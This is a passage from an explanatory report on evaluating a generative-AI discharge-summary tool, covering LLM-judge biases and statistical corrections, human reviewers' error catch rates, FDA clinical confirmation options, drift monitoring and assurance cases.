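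Some of the errors are systematic. A judge comparing two answers may favour the one it reads first (position bias), the longer one (length bias) or one it wrote itself (self-preference). *Efficient Inference for Noisy LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluation* (Chen, Lu and colleagues, 2026) adds that LLM judges tend to avoid extreme categories, which is worrying if the extreme category is "severe". *EuroExec* tried one frontier model as a judge, and the model still showed the behaviour that earlier studies had described.

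Position bias doesn't affect the grading of the discharge tool, because the judge sees one draft at a time. Length bias could, since a long draft may look complete even when it omits an allergy. The company can measure this by adding harmless, accurate detail to a few hundred drafts and counting how many verdicts change.

Self-preference is harder to identify. Fiedler had two judges, Google's Gemma 4 and Mistral Large, mark two older models' answers to biology questions from MMLU-Pro, a benchmark of exam questions. Fiedler measured the judges' performance with Youden's J, which is 1 for a perfect judge and 0 for one no better than chance. Gemma 4 scored 0.53 on answers from Qwen 2.5, made by another company, but only 0.18 on answers from its own predecessor, Gemma 3. Mistral Large, which belongs to neither family, had a similar gap, scoring 0.38 on Qwen's answers and 0.09 on Gemma 3's. Most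 of Gemma 4's gap therefore probably came from something about Gemma 3's answers that made them hard to mark, rather than from favouritism towards a related model.

### Correcting for the judge's mistakes

The discharge company runs its judge on 10,000 drafts, and the judge flags 3.0% of them as containing an error that could change care. At face value, the tool fails Claim A. But some of the flags are false alarms, and the judge also misses some real errors. Two numbers describe these mistakes:

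- Sensitivity is the share of faulty drafts that the judge flags, here 0.85.
- Specificity is the share of sound drafts that the judge passes, here 0.980.

The flagged drafts are a mixture of real errors and false alarms:

flagged rate = true rate × sensitivity + (1 − true rate) × (1 − specificity)

Solving for the true rate gives

true rate = (flagged rate + specificity − 1) / (sensitivity + specificity − 1)

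For the discharge tool, this is (0.030 + 0.980 − 1) / (0.85 + 0.980 − 1) = 0.010 / 0.83, or about 1.2%, so about 120 of the 10,000 drafts are faulty. The judge flags 102 of those, along with 198 sound drafts, so about two-thirds of its flags are false alarms.

Rogan and Gladen published this correction in 1978, and it has long been used to estimate how common a disease is from an imperfect test. *How to Correctly Report LLM-as-a-Judge Evaluations* (Lee, Zeng and colleagues, 2025) recommends it for LLM judges. That paper defines sensitivity as the share of *correct* answers that the judge accepts, so its sensitivity is our specificity, and vice versa. "True" here means what the human graders would have decided, so the correction can't recover a kind of error that they overlook.

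The result depends heavily on the specificity:

| Specificity | Estimated true rate |
|---|---|
| 0.975 | 0.6% |
| 0.980 | 1.2% |
| 0.985 | 1.8% |

A change of one percentage point in the specificity triples the estimated error rate. The sensitivity matters much less. If it were 0.75 or 0.95 instead of 0.85, the estimate would be 1.4% or 1.1%. Because there are about 80 sound drafts for every faulty one, a small change in the rate of false alarms affects the estimate more than a large change in the share of errors caught.

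The company could measure the judge's specificity by running it on the 1,500 drafts that the panel has already graded. With 1,485 sound drafts, a measured specificity of 0.980 would have a 95% interval from about 0.973 to 0.987, which is wider than the range in the table.

*Noisy but Valid* (Feng, Shen and colleagues, 2026) turns this problem into a pass/fail test. If a tool were exactly at the 2% limit, the judge would flag about 3.7% of its drafts. To allow for chance and for uncertainty about the judge, the method lowers the pass threshold from 3.7% to about 2.9% in this case. The judge flagged 3.0%, so the company can't claim a pass. If the drafts are independent, the panel's 1,500 grades were enough to pass Claim A on their own, so the company weakened its evidence by using them only to measure the judge.

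Running the judge on more drafts would barely help, because most of the uncertainty comes from the specificity. Lee and colleagues show that the correction is most useful when about half of all outputs are wrong. Their formula implies that when only 1% are wrong, the judge would have to be right about 99% of the time on both sound and faulty outputs to beat human grading alone. They rated seven judges on the same scale using votes from Chatbot Arena, where people choose between two chatbots' answers, and none was accurate enough to beat human grading alone. On AlpacaEval, an easier benchmark, even the small model GPT-4.1-mini was accurate enough.

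### Making better use of human grades

*Prediction-powered inference* (PPI) combines a small set of human grades with a large set of grades from a machine judge, without estimating the judge's sensitivity and specificity separately. It takes the judge's result on all the drafts and subtracts the judge's average mistake on the drafts that people also graded. Suppose the judge flags 3.0% of all 10,000 drafts and 2.8% of the 1,500 that the panel graded, while the panel found errors in 1.0% of those 1,500. The judge's rate on the panel's drafts is 1.8 points too high, so the estimate for the 10,000 drafts is 3.0% minus 1.8 points, or 1.2%.

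Plain PPI gives full weight to the judge, however poor it is. A refinement called PPI++ starts from the panel's result and makes only a partial adjustment:

estimate = panel's rate + λ × (judge's rate on the 10,000 − judge's rate on the 1,500)

The weight λ (lambda) is larger for a better judge. A useless judge would get a weight near zero, so the panel's result would barely change. The formula from Chen and colleagues gives a λ of about 0.3 for the discharge tool's judge, so the estimate is 1.0% + 0.3 × (3.0% − 2.8%), or about 1.06%.

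The company could also use the judge to choose which drafts people read. *Human Evaluation with Automatic Scores* (2026) recommends this as a practical starting point, with more elaborate corrections only if they prove worthwhile. The panel could grade all 300 flagged drafts and a random 1,200 of the 9,700 that the judge passed. The company would then scale up the error count from the random sample to all 9,700 and add the errors found in the flagged drafts. The graders shouldn't know which group a draft came from.

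The table compares these methods for a true error rate of 1.2%. Each uses 1,500 human grades, and all but the first add 10,000 machine grades. The standard error is how far an estimate typically falls from the true rate by chance.

| Method | Standard error, in percentage points |
|---|---|
| Panel grades a random 1,500 drafts, no judge | 0.28 |
| Direct correction with sensitivity and specificity | 0.49 |
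| Plain PPI | 0.41 |
| PPI++ | 0.24 |
| Panel grades all flagged drafts and 1,200 of the rest | 0.16 |

PPI++ adds about as much precision here as 500 extra human grades, a modest gain from 10,000 machine grades. If the judge raised false alarms on 0.2% of sound drafts instead of 2%, the standard error under PPI++ would fall to about 0.17 points, as if the panel had graded some 3,900 drafts. Using the judge to select which drafts people read works well even with the present judge, because false alarms only add some reading time. But the 1,200 passed drafts would contain only about two faulty ones, so the company should calculate its upper bound with an exact method. These figures treat the drafts as independent, and clustering by hospital would make all the estimates less certain.

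Claim B is harder for a judge to support. A tool at the limit of 1 in 1,000 would make 10 severe errors in 10,000 drafts. If the judge were as accurate on severe errors as on other errors, it would miss one or two of them and raise about 200 false alarms. People could check every flagged draft, but the company would still need a very large human sample to show that few severe errors remained among the drafts the judge had passed.

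The human grades also have to stay current. Lee and colleagues point out that PPI can be biased if the human-graded drafts contain a different share of errors from the rest. The direct correction avoids this problem as long as the judge's sensitivity and specificity stay the same. But Fiedler's biology results show that these rates can differ greatly between models, and in one comparison, reusing them for a second model led to a confident conclusion that the wrong model was better. The discharge company should therefore have people grade a fresh random sample when it changes its foundation model.

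### Who supplies the judge

The FDA says in its discussion paper that adjudicators should be independent of both the sponsor (the company seeking approval) and the model developer. According to the passage Innolitics quotes, this principle "would still be applicable when the expert adjudicator is itself an LLM". If adopted, it would make it hard for the discharge company to grade its drafts with the same foundation model that wrote them.

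Innolitics takes the sentence to mean that the FDA would accept an LLM judge that is independent and qualified. It suggests that people could annotate 1,000 reports instead of 10,000 and leave the rest to the judge. Innolitics sells such testing systems, so it has an interest in this reading, though the reading is natural. The firm had earlier proposed to the FDA that experts audit the judge against acceptance rates above 95%. That threshold would be far too weak for the discharge tool, since a judge that passed every draft would be correct about 99% of the time.

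Grading with an outside model does not make a test independent if the company controls how the model is used. A company that tries five judge models and a dozen prompts can choose the combination that flags the fewest drafts. It should commit to a judge and a prompt before the test, or let an outside evaluator choose them.

The FDA's principle reflects a concern that a judge may share the errors of the system it grades. If a doctor's note contains an ambiguous abbreviation, the tool may expand it into the wrong drug, and a judge built on the same model may misread it the same way and pass the draft. *LLM-as-a-Judge Is Not an Oracle* (2026) acknowledges a related problem in its own experiments. All of the agents and judges came from one model family, so the experiments couldn't separate the faults of LLM judges in general from those of that family. A model also supplied the reference scores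 for 39 of the 54 sets of code, after calibration against human scores for the other 15.

Caban recommends panels of judges from different model families. This should catch some errors that judges from the same family share, but developers train their models on much of the same public text, and two judges from different companies both struggled with Gemma 3's biology answers. Agreement among judges doesn't show that they are right, as with Yorke's eight configurations.

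Shared errors are therefore a reason to keep human graders, but not to give up machine grading. If clinicians grade a random sample that includes drafts the judge passed, a common shared error will appear as a fault the judge missed, and the estimate will account for it. A rare one may not appear, since only 15 of the panel's 1,500 drafts were faulty. The company can test for rare errors separately by planting known errors, such as wrongly expanded abbreviations, in sound drafts and counting how many the judge catches. It should keep those drafts out of the main sample, because planted errors may be easier or harder to spot than the tool's own.

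## Testing in real use and monitoring after release

The clinicians who graded the discharge tool's 1,500 drafts had time to check each one against the notes, and their only job was to find errors. A ward doctor who signs a draft at the end of a shift has less time and other patients waiting. The test therefore couldn't measure how many errors that doctor would miss, or what a family doctor would do with the finished summary. According to Medical Device Network (2025), makers of many AI devices rely mainly on tests of past cases and on fixed benchmarks, which the FDA says are not designed to predict behaviour in real use.

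### A model on its own and in people's hands

A randomised study led from the University of Oxford shows how large the difference can be. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (2026), Bean, Payne and colleagues gave 1,298 people in the UK written descriptions of medical problems. (Andrew Bean also led the review of 445 benchmarks described earlier.) Participants were asked to imagine being the patient, say what might be wrong, and choose where to seek help on a five-step scale from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Doctors had written the ten scenarios and agreed on the answers beforehand. The researchers randomly assigned each participant to use one of three language models or to a control group, which used whatever they normally would at home, such as a search engine.

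When the researchers gave the scenarios directly to the models, the models named a relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right level of care in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right level of care in less than 44.2%, no better than the control group on either measure.

Some of the loss occurred because people left out important symptoms. But the models mentioned a relevant condition in about two-thirds of the conversations or more, usually among several suggestions, and many participants didn't include it in their final answer. Small differences in wording also had large effects. Two people described the symptoms of the same brain haemorrhage in similar words, but one was told to seek emergency care and the other to lie down in a dark room.

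The researchers then had a language model play the patient. These simulated patients did better than the real participants, so a company that tested only with simulated patients would have missed much of the problem. This matters because the FDA is considering virtual patients as a cheap way to automate testing. Wilson Sonsini reports that the agency has asked how manufacturers should account for differences between synthetic and real data.

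All three models in the study (GPT-4o, Llama 3 and Command R+) are now old, and the participants were not ill. A newer model might also ask better follow-up questions. The percentages are therefore a poor guide to current products. But nobody could have predicted a gap of 60 points from the models' own scores, so the maker of a chatbot that advises patients needs results from people using it.

Users of the discharge tool don't type questions, so less can go wrong at the input stage. The company could still run a similar experiment on how doctors use the output, by giving family doctors a set of signed summaries and asking what they would do next for each patient. A summary that mentions a pending blood test in its last line might count as complete under the panel's rubric, yet several doctors might overlook the test.

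### Whether reviewers catch the errors

The hospital relies on a ward doctor to correct each draft. Biro, Handley and colleagues (2025) studied a similar task in *Opportunities and risks of artificial intelligence in patient portal messaging in primary care*. In a simulation, twenty primary care doctors answered 18 patient messages, each with a draft reply presented as AI-written. The researchers had planted errors in four of the drafts. The doctors missed about two-thirds of these errors on average, and 35% to 45% of the doctors sent each faulty draft unchanged.

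Twenty doctors are too few to give a precise rate, and no patient depended on their replies. But errors on a real ward could be even easier to miss because they are much rarer, and psychologists have found that people miss a larger share of targets, such as weapons in luggage, when the targets are rare. More than one in five drafts in the simulation were faulty. If 1% of the discharge tool's drafts contain an error that could change care, a doctor who signs ten a week will see one about every ten weeks.

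*Regulators question human-in-the-loop as AI governance tool* (May 2026) reports that officials from the Bank of England and the Financial Stability Board (FSB), which coordinates financial regulation among major economies, called checking outputs one at a time an inadequate safeguard for generative AI. They want firms to make someone responsible for the whole process in which they use the technology, as they did before AI. In June the FSB asked for comments on 12 "sound practices" for senior managers, according to Investment Week's *FSB outlines guidelines for AI adoption by financial institutions* (2026).

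Sarah Breeden, a deputy governor of the Bank of England, said that having a person check everything an AI agent does is "unlikely to be realistic", in a speech covered by Banking Exchange's *Bank of England Warns AI Agents Could Need New Rules*. Several industry participants had told the Bank much the same, according to its *Summary of AI roundtables* (2026).

These doubts about human review are convincing for software that makes payments or trades faster than anyone could read them, but less so for discharge summaries, which doctors already have to read and sign. A hospital that produces 20,000 summaries a year would have about 385 a week to review. If 1% of the drafts contained an error, 200 a year would be faulty, and doctors who caught only one error in three would still stop about 67 of them. The doctor has also met the patient and may know something that nobody wrote down, such as that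 the patient stopped taking a medicine last week. Making an executive accountable for the process gives the hospital a reason to look for errors, but does not itself detect an error like this.

The officials are right that a signature proves little, so the hospital should measure how many errors its doctors catch, much as Drapeau suggested for medicine factories. It could plant known errors in drafts for past patients and have doctors check them under normal time pressure. If they caught 120 of 200 planted errors, the catch rate would be 60%, give or take about 7 points. Airport security tests screeners during live work by projecting images of weapons onto X-rays of real bags. A hospital could plant errors in live drafts only if the software reliably removed every one before the summary left the hospital, and the risk of missing one is probably not worth taking.

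The company shouldn't use doctors' measured catch rate to justify a worse tool. If it let the drafts' error rate rise to 3% because doctors catch 60% of errors, the signed summaries would have an error rate of 1.2%, but only while doctors kept catching that many. If their catch rate fell to 30%, the error rate in signed summaries would rise to 2.1% with no change in the drafts.

### The FDA's five forms of clinical confirmation

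The FDA's August 2026 discussion paper would have laboratory benchmarks followed by *clinical confirmation*, a check that the finished product works in real or realistic use. Innolitics lists the five forms the agency is considering, in increasing order of rigour and patient exposure to the device. The table applies them to the discharge tool.

| Form | How the company could do it | What it would learn |
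|---|---|---|
| Retrospective evaluation | Run the tool on past stays, as in the 1,500-draft test | How often drafts are wrong when the record is complete |
| Shadow deployment | Run the tool on current patients, record the drafts and hide them from staff | How it copes with today's notes, some of them unfinished when the doctor needs a draft |
| Standardised patient interactions | Have actors play patients on a mock ward while doctors write notes and correct drafts | How doctors use the tool when the researchers know every fact about the patient |
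| Clinician adjudication | Have clinicians judge the tool's work on real cases, with or without knowing its source | Whether signed summaries are better than those doctors write unaided |
| Prospective study | Introduce the tool on some wards, chosen at random, and follow the patients | Whether patients get the right medicines and tests after they go home |

A more rigorous method doesn't always give more useful evidence about a particular product. Actors are ideal for testing a chatbot that talks to patients, but the discharge tool doesn't talk to patients. Shadow deployment ranks only second, but it could reveal a serious fault that the test on past stays would miss. Old records already contain the last laboratory results and the final prescription, whereas in real use a doctor may ask for a draft at noon and change a dose at two o'clock, leaving the draft out of date.

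Shadow deployment can also produce a lot of evidence quickly. If clinicians graded 200 hidden drafts a week, they would have graded 1,600 after eight weeks, more than in the original test, and no patient's care would have depended on them. Shadow deployment can't show whether doctors catch errors, because the doctors treating the patients never see the drafts.

A prospective study can answer that question, but it requires many summaries and many hours of grading. Suppose that 3% of the summaries doctors write unaided contain an error that could change care, and that the tool would reduce this to 2% of signed summaries. To have an 80% chance of detecting the difference at the usual significance level, the study would need about 3,800 summaries in each group. The hospital would take 20 weeks to produce the summaries for both groups, and grading them at 20 minutes each would take more than 2,500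 hours. The study would also have to assign whole wards to use the tool or not, because a doctor who uses it for one patient may start to write other summaries differently. Patients on the same ward resemble each other, so the study would need even more summaries.

The FDA says in its paper that clinical confirmation "might not require a prospective clinical study in every case", but doesn't specify how large the other kinds of study should be. Lenz considers all five methods reasonable and notes that the agency has accepted them for other devices, but expects sample sizes and statistics to be the hard part. Innolitics would rely largely on an LLM judge to measure the error rate, a method whose limits the previous section described.

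### Live testing in finance

Britain's FCA runs a programme, AI Live Testing, in which financial firms test AI with real customers. The FCA received 67 responses when it consulted on the idea (*FS25/5*, 2025). The first group included NatWest, Monzo and Santander. The FCA (2026) then chose eight more firms, including Barclays, Experian and UBS, which began testing in April 2026. Their projects include explanations of credit scores, support for investment decisions and payments by AI agents.

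The FCA's *AI Live Testing Revised Terms of Reference* describes three phases:

1. Discovery: the firm, the FCA and a technical partner called Advai discuss what the system is for, how it works, who oversees it and what could go wrong.
2. Framework validation: they examine whether the firm's planned tests, safeguards and monitoring address those risks.
3. Testing and evaluation: the firm uses the system with real customers and monitors it against the agreed risks and measures. The firm and the regulator then assess the results together.

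The middle phase is the most useful part of this design because the regulator can spot missing measures before launch, while the firm can still add them. For example, a bank that monitors only how quickly its chatbot replies will collect months of data without learning whether customers understood their mortgages. The programme also looks at the firm's whole use of AI, including its staff and controls, which a test of the model alone would leave out.

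Each group spends about six months in the programme, depending on how long it takes to gather enough data. A firm that checked 200 outputs a week for 26 weeks would have 5,200 cases, more than most laboratory tests include. If the cases were independent and none contained a severe error, the rule of three would put the 95% upper bound on the severe error rate at about 1 in 1,700.

The terms of AI Live Testing exclude auditing and technical certification and set no pass mark, so it is not an approval scheme. Firms must have a mature system and some test results before they apply, so participants will probably do better than the average firm. Testing is due to finish by the end of 2026, and the regulator plans to publish an evaluation in the first quarter of 2027. That report will help other firms most if it covers what went wrong and how each firm noticed.

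### When the model changes

*Drift* is a change in performance after release, caused by new inputs, new users or a changed model. The discharge tool, which the company tested on medical wards, could drift if the hospital installed a new record system, surgeons started using the tool, or the supplier updated the foundation model. Supplier updates could affect many organisations. A Bank of England and FCA survey found AI from outside suppliers in 53% of high-materiality systems, those that matter most to UK financial firms (Wraight, 2026, *Third-party AI reaches 53% of high-materiality systems at UK financial firms*).

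*Version pinning* is the simplest protection against a supplier's changes. Suppliers often offer a model under a general name, which points to the latest version, and a dated name, which points to one fixed version. A company that pins its product to the dated name keeps using the version it tested, but it still has to plan for the supplier retiring that version. Pinning also doesn't protect the product from changes in the hospital's notes or in the product's own prompts and filters.

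The contract should therefore require the supplier to give notice before withdrawing a model version, with enough time for the company to test the replacement. Two clinicians have to grade each of 1,500 drafts, and at about 20 minutes per draft for each clinician, that takes 1,000 hours. Five clinicians working full time would need five weeks, not counting time to fix any problems they find. With only 30 days' notice, the company would have to choose between using an untested model and having no product. Innolitics advises makers to negotiate both version pinning and notice now, and the FDA is considering a voluntary file in which suppliers could, among other things, commit to announcing updates.

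The company may not be told about every change, so it also needs a way to detect changes itself. In 2024 Innolitics asked the FDA whether a maker could do this by rerunning a fixed performance test every night. This is a good idea, but the tool's drafts vary from night to night anyway, so the company has to record the normal range of scores before it can recognise an unusual one. The test also can't detect changes at the hospital, only changes in the model, because it reuses a fixed set of old cases.

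How much the company re-tests should depend on the change. If it switches to a new foundation model, it should repeat the whole test, because it has little reason to expect the old error rate to carry over. If it adds a heading to the layout, it could run a few hundred past stays through both versions and have clinicians read the drafts that differ in substance. It should be slow to call a change small, because in the recalls that the FDA studied in the 1990s, most software defects came from changes made after release.

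American device makers can settle some of this in advance through predetermined change control plans. Crowell & Moring points out that a maker must submit the plan with its first application, so it has to decide how it will test a new model before it starts selling the device. The rules are harder to apply when a tool's performance drifts without a deliberate change. Lenz explains that under the FDA's quality regulation, a design change triggers testing after release. If a tool got worse because doctors had started writing shorter notes, the company might never be required to test it again.

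### Sampling live outputs

A company can detect this kind of drift only by looking at current work. The FDA is considering regular reviews in which independent clinicians grade samples of real inputs and outputs against criteria fixed in advance. Suppose clinicians grade 200 of the hospital's drafts, chosen at random, each week, and 1% of drafts normally contain an error that could change care. They will find an average of two faulty drafts a week, but some weeks they will find none and others four or five. The company therefore needs a rule for how high the count must be before it responds.

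If the true error rate is p, the chance of finding at least k faulty drafts in a week is

1 − Σ C(200, i) pⁱ (1 − p)²⁰⁰⁻ⁱ, adding up the terms from i = 0 to i = k − 1

When the error rate p is at its normal 1%, the weekly chance of six or more errors is about 1.6%, so an alarm set at six would sound falsely about once in 60 weeks. If the error rate rose to 3%, the alarm would have about a 55% chance of sounding each week. The chance of it sounding at least once would be about 80% within two weeks and about 96% within four.

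A lower threshold detects problems sooner but wastes more time on false alarms. The chances in the table are rounded to the nearest five points.

| Alarm sounds at | False alarms | Chance each week of detecting a rise to 2% | Chance each week of detecting a rise to 3% |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 errors | about once in 20 weeks | 35% | 70% |
| 6 errors | about once in 60 weeks | 20% | 55% |
| 7 errors | about once in 230 weeks | 10% | 40% |

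An alarm at six is reasonable, since one needless investigation a year is a small burden. But it is poor at detecting a rise to 2%, which would double the number of faulty drafts. To detect smaller changes like this, the company could add up the errors over four weeks and set the alarm at 15. Both rules have about the same chance of detecting a rise to 2% within four weeks, a little over 60%, but the four-week rule gives only about a quarter as many false alarms. The weekly rule is better for sudden changes, so the company might use both.

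These figures assume that errors occur independently. If errors cluster, as when a new template on one ward causes four in the same week, high counts will be more common than the formula predicts. The company should check the threshold against a few months of real counts. It should also look at the errors by ward, since a serious problem on one ward may barely change the total.

Grading 200 drafts a week takes about 67 hours, nearly the weekly hours of two full-time clinicians. The hospital could instead grade 50 a week and apply the table to each four-week total of 200. This would cut grading time to a quarter, but the hospital would then usually need one or two months to detect a rise to 3%.

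The FDA has asked whether "machine-based supervisory agents" could do some of the monitoring. The LLM judge from the previous section, which catches 85% of faulty drafts and wrongly flags 2% of sound ones, could read all 385 drafts each week. It would normally flag about 11, and about 17 if the true error rate rose to 3%. A threshold of 19 flags would give about as many false alarms as the clinicians' rule, and a little over a one-in-three chance of detecting the rise in a given week. People grading only 200 drafts would do better, if they graded accurately. The judge costs far less, so it could usefully supplement a smaller human sample, provided clinicians keep checking the judge.

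Counting the signing doctors' corrections would be cheaper still, but the number of corrections falls both when the tool improves and when doctors stop reading carefully. A hospital would need independent grading to tell which had happened.

### Severe errors and incident reports

The alarm rule is of little use for severe errors. If they occurred at Claim B's limit of 1 in 1,000, clinicians grading 200 drafts a week would find about one every five weeks. Several patients could be harmed before a rise became statistically convincing. The company should instead investigate every severe error as soon as anyone finds it.

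Many of these errors will be found outside the sample, for example when a family doctor notices that a patient is taking two blood thinners or a pharmacist questions a dose. Doctors and pharmacists need an easy way to report such errors, and the company needs enough detail to reproduce them: the notes as they were at the time, the draft, the signed summary and the exact configuration. If the hospital keeps only the signed summary, nobody can tell whether the tool or the doctor introduced the mistake.

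Incident reports show what kinds of fault exist. If one report shows that the tool dropped a medicine after a page break, the company can search all of its past drafts for the same fault and warn every hospital that uses the tool. Incident reports can't provide an error rate, because people miss some errors and report only some of those they see. Ten reports from one hospital and none from another may mean only that staff at the first are more willing to report.

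It is often unclear who is responsible for monitoring a tool after release. Kellie Owens, a medical ethicist at New York University, told MedTech Dive that vendors should supply products that keep working well, but that in her experience "that's not always happening". The vendor is better placed to detect a fault that affects many hospitals, while the hospital is better placed to notice a change in its own notes or staff. Their contract should specify who grades the sampled outputs, who can see the results and who must switch the tool off, so that neither side assumes the other will act on a warning.

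### Whether monitoring can replace testing before release

The FDA is considering whether to "accept greater premarket uncertainty" about a generative AI device if its maker relies more on monitoring after release. Innolitics has argued for this since 2024. It says that a study before release tests one version of a product on one group of patients, months before launch, and that the cost can bankrupt a company that has nothing to sell yet. Monitoring continues for as long as the product is in use and can reveal failures that nobody thought to test for. Innolitics has a commercial interest in the FDA's decision, but it is right that monitoring is more realistic, and the FDA could end up with more evidence than it gets now.

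The FDA is already trying something similar. MedTech Dive reports that its TEMPO pilot lets some digital health companies sell products without prior authorisation while they collect data from real use. One participant, Limbic, offers cognitive behavioural therapy through phone calls with an AI voice agent.

The main objection is that patients are exposed to errors a longer test would have caught. Suppose the company releases the discharge tool after a small test, and its true error rate turns out to be 3% instead of 1%. One hospital would get about eight extra faulty drafts a week. The weekly alarm would take just under two weeks on average to sound, and by then the hospital would have received about 14 extra faulty drafts. If the company had launched in 50 hospitals at once, they would have received about 700 in total, and more would follow while the company decided what to do.

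The trade-off is worse for severe errors. To support Claim B through monitoring, clinicians grading 200 drafts a week would have to find no severe errors for 15 weeks. The hospital would produce nearly 5,800 drafts in that time. If the tool made severe errors at three times the permitted rate, about 17 of those drafts would contain one, unless someone stopped it sooner.

Companies' incentives also change after release. Before approval, a company has to produce evidence in order to sell its product. Afterwards, more evidence can only threaten its sales. Hospitals may also have reorganised their work around the tool and be reluctant to give it up. Accepting later data in place of certainty before approval would therefore work only if the FDA could enforce the monitoring and withdraw a product that fails. Lenz thinks the agency's ideas for controls after release may need new legal powers. She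 also notes that the FDA has offered to accept later data before, in its guidance on weighing benefits and risks, but has been reluctant to do so in practice.

Realistic evidence doesn't always require putting patients at risk. The Oxford researchers found their 60-point gap using volunteers and invented illnesses. Shadow deployment runs a system on real patients' cases without affecting their care. A test on 1,500 past hospital stays takes about 1,000 hours of clinicians' time, a modest expense for a company that wants to sell to hospitals. It would be hard to justify leaving patients to discover an error that any of these methods would have found.

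The case for the trade is much stronger when only real use can answer the question, such as whether doctors still read the drafts carefully after six months. No affordable study before release could show that. The company could start on two wards of one hospital, with clinicians grading every draft, and add hospitals only after a set number of weeks below the limit. If the tool proved worse than the tests suggested, a few dozen patients would have received its summaries instead of several thousand.

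## Reporting the evidence and having it checked independently

The company with the discharge tool now has a panel's marks for 1,500 drafts, an upper bound on the error rate, an estimate of how much clustering matters and a plan for monitoring, probably in separate files written by different people. A hospital's medical director has to decide from these whether her doctors should use the tool. She needs to know what the company claims, why the evidence supports its claims and where they could be wrong. She also needs a reason to trust documents written by the seller.

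### An assurance case for the discharge tool

An *assurance case* is a structured argument that links a claim about a system to the evidence for it. Operators of nuclear plants, railways and offshore platforms have long written assurance cases for safety.

Test reports usually leave out the argument that links their results to their conclusions. The panel found errors that could change care in 15 of 1,500 drafts, but this supports a claim about future patients only if the sample was random, the panel marked the drafts correctly and next year's patients resemble last year's. An assurance case includes each step of the argument and the doubts about it, so that a reader can challenge a particular step.

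The company's main claim might be that ward doctors can safely use the tool to draft discharge summaries for adults leaving general wards, provided they check and sign each draft. Four smaller claims support it.

| Claim | Evidence | Doubts | Verdict |
|---|---|---|---|
| Claim A: fewer than 2% of drafts contain an error that could change care | 15 such drafts in a random 1,500; the upper bound is 1.54% if the cases are independent | Errors may cluster by hospital, and the panel may have missed some | Holds only if clustering is weak and the grading is sound |
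| Claim B: fewer than 1 in 1,000 drafts contain a severe error | None in the same 1,500 | The upper bound is 0.2%, twice the limit | Unproven |
| Ward doctors catch many of the errors | A trial with planted errors, under normal time pressure | Doctors may be less alert when errors are rarer | Depends on the trial |
| The company will notice if the tool gets worse | Weekly grading of 200 random drafts, with an alarm at six faulty ones | The alarm is slow to detect a doubling of the error rate and of little use for severe errors | Holds for large changes |

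The two doubts about Claim A are more serious together than apart. If errors were independent, the tool could have had 20 faulty drafts and still passed, so the panel could have missed five without changing the result. But with a correlation of only 0.01 between cases from the same hospital, the bound is 1.97%, and a single missed error would push it past 2%. A company that discussed each doubt in a separate report could truthfully call both small and miss their combined effect.

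For Claim B, the company can test more drafts. If cases are independent, another 1,495 drafts with no severe errors would bring the total to the 2,995 that the claim requires. Grading them would take clinicians about another 1,000 hours, and clustering would add to that. New drafts from hospitals outside the first ten would also help settle the doubts about clustering in Claim A. The company should then publish the combined result for Claim A, even if it is worse than the first.

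Alternatively, the company can reduce the harm by restricting the tool's use while Claim B remains unproven. For example, doctors could write the sections on medicines and allergies, where many of the most dangerous errors would occur. The company should also say what its evidence does support, which is a severe error rate below 1 in 500, again if cases are independent. A hospital that discharges 20,000 patients a year would have to plan for as many as 40 drafts with a severe error instead of 20, and might decide that its doctors' checks make this tolerable. But neither the restriction nor the hospital's decision would prove Claim B, so the company still couldn't report a pass.

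### Keeping figures tied to the tests behind them

The people who approve an AI system often have no way to question the figures they see. *VERA* (Quériaux, Bachellery and colleagues, 2026) describes this problem at the bank BNP Paribas, where engineers ran the tests and brought a summary slide to the review meeting. When a reviewer asked what lay behind one model's score of 0.50 for disclosing that it is an AI, someone had to search a 209-line log to find the ten answers it was based on. A score based on so few answers is very uncertain, but reviewers could not tell that from the slide. Staff also wrote the release documents after the tests, so a document could lose its connection to the run it described.

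The bank's dashboard, VERA, lets reviewers open any score to see the tests and a sample answer, and every document it exports identifies the run that produced the figures. In a study of ten people, mostly research staff, participants took an average of 30 seconds to find facts with the dashboard and 56 seconds with the raw files. Everyone used the two in the same order, so practice may explain part of the difference. VERA also runs public benchmarks on models, so its scores have all the limits of benchmarks.

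The discharge company could still include similar links. In its assurance case, the figure of 15 faulty drafts should link to the test plan, the exact configuration, the drafts and each clinician's marks. The medical director will probably never open most of these files, but an outside evaluator would need them.

### What the reporting formats record

Several researchers have proposed standard formats for reporting an evaluation. Staufer and colleagues found in a survey that reports seldom identify who chose and paid the evaluators, and they designed "audit cards" to record such details. In *Evaluation Cards*, Reuel, Chim and colleagues (2026) describe an online system they built to gather published benchmark results into standard records. Yorke showed in an experiment that configurations with equal accuracy can give different results in many cases, and suggests a short "assurance record"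 for public bodies. The table compares the main fields of the three formats.

| What a reader needs to know | Audit cards | Evaluation Cards | Yorke's record |
|---|---|---|---|
| Intended use | The goal and context of the evaluation | What the benchmark is meant to measure | The use, and why errors or variation matter there |
| Configuration | Whether the test covered the model alone or the software around it | Prompt format and model settings, with a flag if they are missing | Model version and configuration |
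| Test cases | Depends on the type of test | How the benchmark's makers built and divided it | Population tested, and any cases left out |
| Results | How to interpret the scores | The exact subtest and scoring rule, and any conflicting results from others | The overall result, plus changes in individual answers and errors that configurations share |
| Evaluators | Expertise, background, selection and pay | Whether the developer or an outsider ran the test | The person responsible |
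| Access and resources | Access to the system, time, computing power and funding | Not a main field | Not a main field |
| Human review of outputs | Not a main field | Not a main field | The rule that sends outputs to a person |
| When to test again | Changes that would make the findings obsolete | Whether the model or benchmark is still in use | Triggers for further action |
| Gaps | Assumptions and limitations | Missing information | Properties that nobody tested |

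Audit cards are the most useful of these for judging whether to believe an evaluator. They also include a justification for each important choice, which brings them closest to an assurance case. An evaluator who had only a week with the discharge tool and no access to the patients' notes would have to say so. Evaluators can still use the format while keeping some details confidential, for example by describing a team's background without naming its members.

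Few people fill in forms, so Reuel and colleagues fill in most of each Evaluation Card automatically from public sources and show readers what is missing. Their system also traces each score to the test behind it. For instance, one model's reported 0.994 "on MATH" is its accuracy on one part of a version called MATH-500.

The first results from the system suggest that outsiders seldom check benchmark scores and often lack the information to do so. The system covers 5,816 models and more than 100,000 results. For 96.5% of the combinations of model, benchmark and measure, at least one basic setting needed to repeat the test was missing. Where a developer and an outsider had reported the same result, outsiders had filled in 16.6% of these settings and developers none. For 98.2% of the pairs of model and benchmark, only one party had reported results. When several organisations reported the same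 measure, their results differed by more than the researchers' 5% threshold in about half of cases. Different settings probably explain many of these differences, but nobody can confirm this without knowing the settings.

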